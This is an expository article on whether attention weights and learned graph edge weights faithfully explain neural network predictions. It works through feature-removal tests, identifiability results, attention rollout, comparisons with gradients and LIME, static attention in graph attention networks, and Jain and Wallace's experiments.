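# Are attention weights and learned graph edges faithful explanations? Feature-removal tests and their limits

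## What the weights are, and what it means for them to be faithful

Attention weights and learned edge weights are numbers inside a neural network that set how much information passes from one part of the input to another. An attention weight sets how much of one word or image patch goes into the network's representation of another. A learned edge weight does the same for two connected nodes in a graph, such as two atoms in a molecule or two speed sensors on a road network. Because the weights are easy to extract and plot, researchers often show them as a heatmap over the input and read it as a ranking of what mattered to the prediction. To test whether the ranking is correct, researchers usually remove the top-ranked parts of the input and see how the output changes.

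Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, print such a heatmap for a film review. The reviewer considered leaving the theatre after fifteen minutes and judged the film a waste of time. A classifier that scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) gave this one 0.01, with a high attention weight on the word "waste". The heatmap shows only that this weight was high, though it is easy to conclude from it that the classifier called the review negative because of that word. That conclusion is true only if the output depended on "waste" in a way that the weight tracks. Readers know that "waste" is a damning word in a film review, but their knowledge is not evidence either way about whether the classifier relied on it.

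### Attention, step by step

Text enters a network as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer updates each vector by mixing in information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version along with the Transformer, the architecture most language models use.

The layer first multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position. Each dot product is a score, and it is high when query and key point in similar directions. The layer then divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. Without this step the dot products of long vectors tend to grow large, and the learning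 signal that passes through the next step nearly vanishes. That next step is the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. What comes out are the attention weights: non-negative numbers that sum to one. Finally the layer multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. With all queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is

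$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose a sentence has three tokens and the scaled scores for one query are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. Each weight is therefore the proportion of one value vector in the mixture. The formula does not include the final prediction, which other parts of the network compute later from the mixture.

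The film-review classifier is simpler than a Transformer. A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, runs over the review in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention step scores these vectors, applies the softmax and takes the weighted sum, which a last layer turns into the output. There is one weight per word, so there is one obvious heatmap. A Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own trained matrices, and it stacks the layers. The encoder that Vaswani and colleagues built had six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 tables of weights for a single sentence. For a sentence of twenty tokens, each table has 400 entries. A single heatmap from such a model therefore shows either one head or an average over many. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) also points out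 that the input to an attention module is not necessarily the model's own input, because in the higher layers the weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

Researchers hoped that attention weights would help explain models even before the Transformer. In 2016, Li and colleagues, whom Jain and Wallace quote, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". A year later, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit, and that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) attribute the appeal to attention's explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read, whereas earlier recurrent networks had only opaque internal states.

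### Where learned edge weights come from

A graph network keeps a vector for every node and updates it, layer after layer, from the vectors of neighbouring nodes. In the common case where a layer simply adds up what arrives, the general form that Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give comes to

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \to v} c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u,h_v)\Big)$$

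where $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $\psi$ computes the message that node $u$ sends to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is the coefficient on that edge, and $\phi$ combines the old vector with the total. In some networks the coefficient is always 1. In others it follows from how many neighbours the two nodes have. Neither involves any learning, and nobody would read such a coefficient as an explanation.

Graph attention makes the coefficient depend on the content of the nodes. In the design of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small trained function takes the vectors of nodes $i$ and $j$ and returns a score $e_{ij}$. A softmax over the neighbourhood of $i$ (its direct neighbours and $i$ itself) turns the scores into weights,

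$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

and the new vector of $i$ is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, usually passed through a further nonlinear function. The data fix which edges exist; attention sets how much each one carries, afresh for every input. Veličković and colleagues describe the raw score as the "importance" of one node's features to another, and they suggest that studying the weights may help people interpret the model.

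Self-explainable graph networks keep explanation and prediction in separate parts. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the design as

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and gives every edge, or every node, a score between 0 and 1. A threshold, or a rule that keeps the $k$ highest scores, then selects a subgraph. The classifier $g$ predicts from that subgraph, which also serves as the explanation. Because the classifier gets only the subgraph, the prediction would seem to rest on it, but this argument doesn't cover the extractor, which has the whole graph to work from. The subgraph does not show why the extractor chose it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, accepts the same argument for language models in which one part extracts a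 snippet and passes only that snippet on, and describes their explanations as faithful "by construction".

Forecasting models have a further kind of edge weight, which belongs to no single input at all. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, wanted to predict traffic speeds from road sensors, and worried that a map of the roads would both miss real dependencies between sensors and include connections that do not matter. Their model therefore learns an adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for every ordered pair of sensors. Training adjusts two smaller tables, $E_1$ and $E_2$, each with a row of ten numbers per sensor, and the matrix is

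$$\tilde{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_1E_2^{T})\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Current traffic appears nowhere in this formula. For the 207 sensors of the Los Angeles data that Wu and colleagues used, the trained model applies the same 207-by-207 matrix in the morning rush and at midnight. The design has lasted: *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* calls Graph WaveNet "ubiquitous in the research community" in 2025. Some later models blur the line between a fixed matrix and attention. *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* (2023) describes one that starts from such a matrix and uses self-attention to adapt it to the current input.

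### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people. A faithful one accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction. They imagine a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the program's explanation for its actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

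An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heatmap highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust predictions when the heatmap highlights punctuation, yet every heatmap would be false as an account of the model. They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking annotators whether the highlighted words look right measures plausibility, even if the annotators are experts. Kadem and Zheng point out that a model may solve a task by a method no person would use, in which case a faithful explanation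 will look odd.

A heatmap only ranks parts of the input, so it can hardly be expected to show a model's whole reasoning process. DeYoung and colleagues set a narrower standard, by which a faithful explanation picks out the inputs that the model most relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant than others, which an experimenter can test by erasing those parts. They add that this kind of test assumes the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption they report without endorsing. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. For them, the useful question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. They are stricter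 than DeYoung and colleagues about models designed to be interpretable, and hold that a claim of "inherent interpretability" must pass the same tests as any other.

In a dispute over whether attention explains anything, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a valid explanation need not be unique. Attention scores offer one account of a prediction, they held, and the existence of another account does not make the first one false. The film review shows why this is reasonable, since a classifier might well arrive at "negative" from either the thought of leaving the theatre or the word "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter grant, however, that uniqueness matters to anyone who wants to know how the model as a whole connects inputs to outputs. If the same model can produce very different sets of weights for the same prediction, one set will not reveal that connection.

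### The skeleton of a removal test

Most automatic tests of faithfulness work the same way. The experimenter ranks the features (words, image patches, edges) by weight, removes them starting with the highest, and measures the change in the model's output, then repeats this with features chosen at random. The random baseline is necessary because deleting a third of the words from any review is likely to change the output somewhat. A drop supports the ranking only to the extent that it exceeds the drop from a random deletion of the same size.

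Each step can be done in more than one way. Removing a word might mean deleting it or replacing it with a blank. For graphs, Di Mauro and colleagues note that removal might mean taking an edge out, so that the network recalculates the coefficients on the remaining edges, or leaving the graph intact and blocking only the message sent along that edge. The test might measure the probability of the class the model originally predicted, or the model's accuracy over a whole data set. These two measures can give conflicting results. For example, a word that leads the model to a wrong answer has a large effect on its prediction, but removing that word raises accuracy.

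Removing only the highlighted features tests how necessary they are, since the output changes more when they are more necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, one keeps them and removes everything else; the less the output changes, the more sufficient they are. DeYoung and colleagues call necessity "comprehensiveness", because a strong signal left after removal suggests that the explanation missed something. For graphs, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) draws the same distinction between perturbing the explanation and perturbing its complement, where perturbation can include milder changes than deletion.

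Necessity and sufficiency are logically independent. A crude classifier might output "negative" if a review contains "waste" or "boring". For a review that contains both, either word is sufficient for the output and neither is necessary. If the classifier instead required both words, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone.

Leave-one-out, the smallest removal experiment, removes a single feature, keeps everything else, and records the change in output as that feature's importance. Chaszczewicz's overview includes a question-answering model that is asked where Sandra is, given the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden". The largest attention weight falls on "garden". A leave-one-out test would delete one word at a time, including "garden", and run the model again after each deletion. A researcher could then compare the ranking by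 these scores with the ranking by attention. But single deletions have limits. For example, leave-one-out gives both words in the "waste or boring" classifier a score of zero.

### Three different questions

Faithfulness concerns only whether the classifier relied on the word "waste". Whether the word carries information about a review being negative is a separate question. It surely does, and one could establish this by counting words in reviews without any classifier. Whether the word caused the viewer's low opinion of the film is a third question, and the answer is obviously no, since the opinion came before the word. These questions are easy to tell apart for film reviews but easy to confuse for genes or road sensors.

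Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the first two questions can have different answers. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. They then divided the credit for the predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each feature adds as the features become known one by one, in every possible order. The method needs a rule for filling in features that are not yet known. If the rule fills them in without regard to the known features, body mass index gets no credit, which is right for a model that never used it. If the rule uses values that fit the known features, body mass index gets credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

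Chen and colleagues regard both answers as correct, for different purposes. A loan applicant who has been refused needs to know what the bank's model used. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug cares little which of several correlated genes one model happened to pick, and wants the credit spread over all of them. An explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model may therefore not be what the biologist needs.

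Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a related distinction between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world, which they insist "must not be conflated". In their example, a simple linear model fitted to data on Portuguese pupils predicts 0.77 of a point more in mathematics for every extra point in Portuguese. Because the model has so few parts, each with a definite meaning, one can read that number as a fact about the pupils. But it is an association, and doesn't show whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade. The individual parts of a neural network generally have no such meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that only the model as a whole represents the world, and that without further assumptions it reveals associations, not causes. This is a reason to be cautious when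 someone presents a single attention weight or matrix entry as a discovery.

Wu and colleagues draw conclusions about real traffic from their trained matrix. Some columns contain many high values, and they infer that the corresponding sensors are "influential". Sensor 9, which has a strong column, sits near the intersection of several main roads, while sensor 47, which has a weak one, sits on a single road. The inference is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since it fits what people expect of a junction. A removal test could examine whether the forecasts rely on sensor 9, but it would not establish whether congestion at the junction slows traffic elsewhere. A sensor can be an excellent predictor of distant roads simply because the same rush hour fills them all.

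## What the mathematics implies about the weights

Suppose the film-review classifier reads a review in which only two words get any weight, "film" and "waste". Suppose also that the weighted sum of value vectors passes through one linear layer and comes out as a score, negative for a bad review. Each value vector then amounts to a single number, which is the score the review would get if that word had all the weight. Let this number be 0.1 for "film" and −3 for "waste". With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is

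$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = -0.21$$

The review comes out as negative, and the heatmap shows a dark patch over "film".

One way to find out how much each word mattered is to set its term in the sum to zero and leave the other term alone. Zeroing "film" moves the score to −0.30, a change of 0.09. Zeroing "waste" moves it to 0.09, a change of 0.30. By this test "waste" matters more than three times as much as "film", with a ninth of the weight. Another way is to delete the word from the input and run the softmax again, so that the remaining word takes all the weight. Deleting "film" sends the score to −3, a change of 2.79, while deleting "waste" sends it to 0.1, a change of only 0.31. Now "film" matters nine times as much. Both are reasonable removal tests on the same model and the same review, and they rank the words in opposite orders. (Experimenters who remove edges from graphs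 face the same choice.)

### The general rule

Let $a$ be the weight of the word to be deleted, $c$ its value and $y$ the output. Write $r$ for the output after deletion. If the scores of the other words stay as they were, the new softmax divides each of their weights by $1-a$, so $r$ is the old weighted average of everything except the deleted word. Hence $y = ac + (1-a)r$. Solving for $r$ and subtracting it from $y$ gives the change:

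$$y - r = \frac{a(c-y)}{1-a}$$

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) also derives this expression, and shows that down-weighting a word very slightly, instead of deleting it, changes the output in proportion to $a(c-y)$. In both cases the weight multiplies the difference between the word's value and the output. Zeroing the term changes the output by $ac$, so the weight multiplies the value itself.

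In the two-word review, deletion ranks the words as their weights do, but this is an accident of having only two. The change also equals $a(c-r)$, and with two words $r$ is simply the other word's value, so the distance is 3.1 for both. A third word is enough to break the agreement. Here the output is 1, and each change is the old output minus the new one:

| Word | Weight | Value | Change if zeroed | Change if deleted |
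|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| superb | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| dull | 0.2 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.75 |

Half of all the weight falls on "acting", yet deleting it does nothing, because its value equals the average of the rest.

### Sign and length

Because attention weights are never negative, a heatmap colours "superb" and "dull" alike, although they push the score in opposite directions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives a real example from a sentiment classifier. Several explanation methods, including attention, marked "questionable" as important, but only those with signed scores showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Only attention ranked "popular" first. Removal experiments are needed to measure how often heavily weighted words push against a trained model's prediction.

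Value vectors also differ in length, and a large attention weight $a$ on a very short vector adds little to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert a\,f(x)\rVert$, where $f(x)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The paper applied this measure to BERT, a widely studied Transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the lengths of $f(x)$ had a standard deviation equal to 22% of their mean.

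That variation is modest but not random. BERT's input contains separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends and have no content of their own. Earlier researchers had noticed that these tokens attract very large weights and had guessed that a head attends to them when no other token is useful to it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders), against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors therefore largely cancel out the large weights, which supports the earlier guess. Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between length and rarity was 0.75, while the correlation between weight and rarity was only 0.06.

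The correction helped in word alignment, a task with a known answer. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word first with the German word that had the largest weight, and then with the one that had the longest weighted vector. They compared both sets of pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, using vector length instead of weight lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0, slightly better than one standard alignment program (28.4) and worse than another (21.0).

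A vector's length still has no sign, and it doesn't show whether two long vectors cancel each other. In the two-word review, the corrected scores are 0.09 for "film" and 0.30 for "waste". These are the effects of zeroing each term, so they rank the two words in the wrong order for predicting the effects of deletion.

### Different weights, same output

In the three-word review, weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 also produce an output of exactly 1. "Superb" now has the largest weight, but the output is the same, so the change cannot affect anything later in the network. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that weights can normally vary in this way when the input is long. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. In BERT, each head's value vectors contain 64 numbers. Once a text has more than 64 tokens,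 some value vectors must be combinations of others, and the weights on them can change without altering the output. If $d_s$ is the number of tokens and $d_v$ the length of a value vector, there are at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights while keeping their sum at one. For 128 tokens, there are at least 63. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay positive if the change is small enough, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

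Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. It equals the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, and beyond that the two differ more as the text gets longer. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention lacks the raw weights' peak on the separator tokens, which agrees with the result about vector lengths. However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another unique projection, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

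Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof, which doesn't account for limits on the weights a head can produce. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which in a standard Transformer also have only 64 entries, and this limits the tables of scores it can form. For each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights that satisfied the conditions of Brunner and colleagues. The head could have produced none of these tables. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, but still not guaranteed to be unique. They also built a Transformer with value vectors of 512 numbers, in which the weights could no longer be changed without changing the output for reviews of up to about 380 tokens.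 Its accuracy on ten text-classification tasks was about equal to or better than that of the ordinary design.

The objection seems right, but it matters less than it might appear. Even if the head could never have produced the alternative weights, a large weight may still lie in the part that has no effect on the output. Weights that are uniquely determined by the output also need not rank the inputs by importance. In the two-word review, only one set of weights gives the output, yet the two removal tests still give conflicting results.

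Retraining can also produce different weights. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues on Transformers that learn a simple formal language of nested brackets. Ordinary training led to very different solutions, and a single layer's attention pattern could be close to random in a highly accurate model.

### Mixed hidden states and attention rollout

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much the layers of a Transformer mix the tokens. For each position in each layer of BERT, they calculated each input token's share of the vector from how sensitive the vector was to small changes in that token. After the first layer, the token at a given position accounted for a median of 30.6% of its own vector. After the sixth layer the figure was 14.4%, and after the last 10.7%. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share in 30% of cases. A trained linear map could still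 identify the original token among those in the same sentence for 93% of last-layer vectors. There is therefore some basis for labeling a high-layer vector with its word, but an attention weight on that vector applies to a mixture of tokens, not to the word itself.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised attention rollout to trace weights back to the input. Each attention module in a Transformer has a residual connection, which adds the module's input to its output, so a position keeps some of its old content whatever it attends to. Abnar and Zuidema allow for this by averaging the table of weights $W_l$ in layer $l$ with the identity matrix $I$. They then multiply the tables from all layers:

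$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the contributions of all routes from an input token to a position in the top layer, where a route's contribution is the product of the weights along it. In an example with two tokens and two layers, position 1 in the upper layer gives weights of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to position 2. Averaging with the identity changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. If the averaged weights in the lower layer are 0.7 and 0.3 for position 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 for position 2, then token 1's share of position 1's final vector is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, compared with the raw upper-layer weight of 0.2.

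In its usual form, rollout averages the heads and assumes that the residual connection always supplies exactly half of each layer's output. It ignores value vectors and the feed-forward network in each layer, so a separator with a very short value vector counts as much as any other token with the same weight. The resulting scores have no sign and don't depend on the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates each image patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest. The map that is meant to explain why a model chose "scratch" over "dent" would therefore also be the explanation for "dent". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, and not for how the hidden states evolve.

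Rollout's record in tests is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They compared the weights with leave-one-out scores, obtained by replacing each word in turn with a placeholder. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the weights with input gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes in each word. The top-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on simplifying assumptions. They add that in models where each token attends only to earlier ones, rollout will favour the start of the text unless corrected.

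### Attention against gradients and LIME

Gradients and LIME are post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training by observing how its output responds to changes in the input. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for what such methods return on an attention model, so that one can compare them with the weights term by term. Their model has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output. It has no residual connections and no nonlinear functions besides the softmax. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the input vector of token $t$ is

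$$\nabla_t = a_t\left[\,W_v^{T}W_\ell^{T} + \frac{c_t-y}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^{T}q\,\right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that make values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $d$ is the length of a key, and $q$ is the query of the token from which the model classifies. The left-hand term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value, and the right-hand term is the effect of changing its weight. The factor $c_t-y$ is the same distance that appears in the rule for deletion.

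Because $a_t$ multiplies the whole bracket, gradients and attention will tend to correlate in this model even if the bracket varies widely from token to token. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the correlations found in experiments, but warn that it may not hold for deeper models. The shared factor also makes a moderate correlation weak evidence that the weights measure importance.

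LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, here by replacing them with a placeholder, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The coefficient of each word is its importance. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_t c_t - a^{h}_t c^{h}_t\right)$$

where $a^h_t$ and $c^h_t$ are the weight and value that the placeholder would have at that position in a text made only of placeholders. LIME thus measures something close to the effect of zeroing a term, relative to a placeholder. If a token's value is zero, its attention weight drops out of the formula however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues count this in LIME's favour, since the model has discarded the token.

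The approximation assumes many random deletions, a long text within a much longer input window, no repeated words, and bounds on the values and on the attention scores before normalisation. It was still fairly accurate for a 99-token review with repeated words. But the bounds on the scores force every weight towards zero as the window grows, so the theorem describes attention spread thinly over many tokens and doesn't cover a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on one word. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more insight than the weights do. This is convincing for their model as far as sign and value are concerned, but it does not show that LIME is correct, because LIME's result depends on the placeholder.

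### Why one score per word is not enough

Many explanation methods give each word a score and treat the scores as additive, so removing a word should lower the output by its score. Leemann and colleagues prove that a Transformer cannot behave this way, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. In an additive model with a score of 1.5 for "perfect", the text "perfect perfect" must score 1.5 more than "perfect" alone. In a Transformer, two identical tokens get weights of one half each, and the average of two identical value vectors is the same vector. The output is therefore the same for any number of repetitions. This argument applies to every layer and any number of heads. It assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, the vectors that real Transformers use to encode each token's position.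 With them, a network could in principle detect the length of the text and undo the averaging, but Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of reasonable size could do this for all texts.

The researchers checked the claim on unmodified models. They generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, labeled them using an additive rule, and trained several networks on them. When the input was the word "perfect" repeated more and more times, a plain fully connected network's output increased roughly as the rule required, while the Transformers' output stayed almost the same. Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, were too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

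Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two scores. A word's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight among other words through a softmax. This is the model of the two-word review, and one can recover both scores from outputs alone. "Film" by itself yields 0.1 and "waste" yields −3. Since the pair yields −0.21, the weight of "film" must be (−0.21 + 3)/(0.1 + 3), or 0.9. In reviews that Leemann and colleagues analysed, "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it. When they removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with a squared error up to 70% lower than that of the best competing method. On a benchmark that uses only the order of the words, however, it only matched Shapley values.

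This suggests that additive scores misstate the size of effects more than their order, and the deletion rule shows when the error will be serious. If the deleted words together hold a weight of $S$, the output changes by the sum of their $a(c-y)$ terms divided by $1-S$. Ten words with 1% of the weight each have a joint effect about 10% larger than the sum of their separate effects, which is tolerable. If the deleted words hold most of the weight, adding up their separate effects can be badly misleading. SLALOM is also limited, because it scores single tokens and does not describe the meaning of a phrase.

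### One ranking for the whole graph

Edge weights in the original graph attention network have a more specific defect. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, start from the score that Veličković and colleagues defined for node $i$ and its neighbour $j$, and split it into two parts:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(p_i + s_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ depends only on node $i$ and $s_j$ only on node $j$. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so it preserves their order, as does the softmax that follows. The attention weights for any node $i$ therefore rank its neighbours in order of $s_j$, which does not depend on $i$, so every node in the graph uses the same ranking. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

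Node $i$ can change how much its neighbours' weights differ, but not their order. For two neighbours with $s$ equal to 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 if $p_i$ is 0. If $p_i$ is −3, both sums are negative, and a LeakyReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 brings the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. With several heads, each head has its own ranking.

Brody and colleagues designed a task that static attention cannot solve. Half the nodes in a graph have a letter and a number, and the other half have only a letter. The network must find the number that belongs to each letter, so each letter-only node has to attend to a different neighbour. A graph attention network with one head could not fit even its training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. A version that applies the LeakyReLU before the final trained vector, which they call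 GATv2, reached 100% accuracy on both the training data and new graphs. It also did better than the original on all 12 standard benchmarks they tried.

Within one head, the ranking of edges is therefore a ranking of nodes. A large weight from a road junction to a nearby street is no evidence of a special relation between the two, because the junction may rank high for every street connected to it.

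### From possible models to trained ones

Every layer of the original design has static attention, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Most of the other results show only what is possible. The two-word review proves that a large weight can go with a small effect, and Brunner and colleagues prove that other weights could have given the same output, but neither result shows how often a trained model's weights rank its inputs wrongly.

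By the deletion rule, the weights rank words correctly if they differ much more from word to word than the distances $c-y$ do. If a head gives one word twenty times the weight of another, the order reverses only if the second word's distance is at least twenty times the first's. Such reversals may be uncommon for ordinary words in BERT, whose vector lengths vary moderately and have little to do with the weights, but they are plainly common for separators. However, length is only a rough guide to $c-y$, and a word has no single $c$ in a deep network with many heads, since each layer transforms what the last one mixed. Whether a particular model's weights track its behaviour therefore has to be measured on that model. The results can vary widely. In Abnar and Zuidema's tests, the same rollout formula had a correlation with input gradients of 0.54 on verb number and 0.13 on sentiment.

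## Experiments that compare attention with other measures or replace it

Jain and Wallace set out in 2019 to measure whether the attention weights of trained models explain their predictions, which as far as they knew nobody had formally done. They trained recurrent classifiers, like the one behind the film-review heatmap, on twelve data sets. Some models judged the sentiment of reviews or the topic of news stories. Others read hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words for signs of diabetes, answered questions about a passage, or decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their argument has three premises:

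1. If attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of each word's importance.
2. If they explain predictions faithfully, different weights should lead to different predictions.
3. In trained recurrent models, neither of these things happens consistently.

*Attention is not Explanation* concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations and should not be treated as though it did. Critics disputed its premise that different attention weights should produce different predictions within the year, and its premise that attention weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance somewhat later.

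### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For every test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. The gradient measured how the output responds to a word when the attention weights are held fixed. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

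The table gives average correlations with attention for some of the data sets. The averaging model is a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention step, so no word's vector contains information from its neighbours.

| Data set | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
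| AG News (world news) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes (patients without it) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The averaging model's high figures are unsurprising because, with the weights fixed, a word affects the output only through its own vector, so its weight multiplies its gradient directly. In the recurrent model, a word affects the vectors at many positions, each with its own weight. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the recurrent model's lower figures, since the network attends to the mixed vectors but the heatmap shows the weights over the original words.

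In long texts, Kendall's τ can be low even when two rankings agree on the most important words. If two rankings of 100 words agree perfectly on the top five and order the other 95 at random, their heatmaps will look nearly identical, but τ will be only about 0.10, because 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem and gave two reasons for thinking that it did not explain their results. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, although the same unimportant words were present; the inference data set was an exception. Second, attention agreed with leave-one-out far better in the averaging model than in the recurrent model, by about 0.375. Noise from unimportant words therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but they admit that attention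 may still agree with the other measures on the few words at the top.

### Replacing the weights by hand

To test premise 2, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. The median change was 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the film review with the high weight on "waste". They found many texts where one word had a very large weight but shuffling made little difference to the output.

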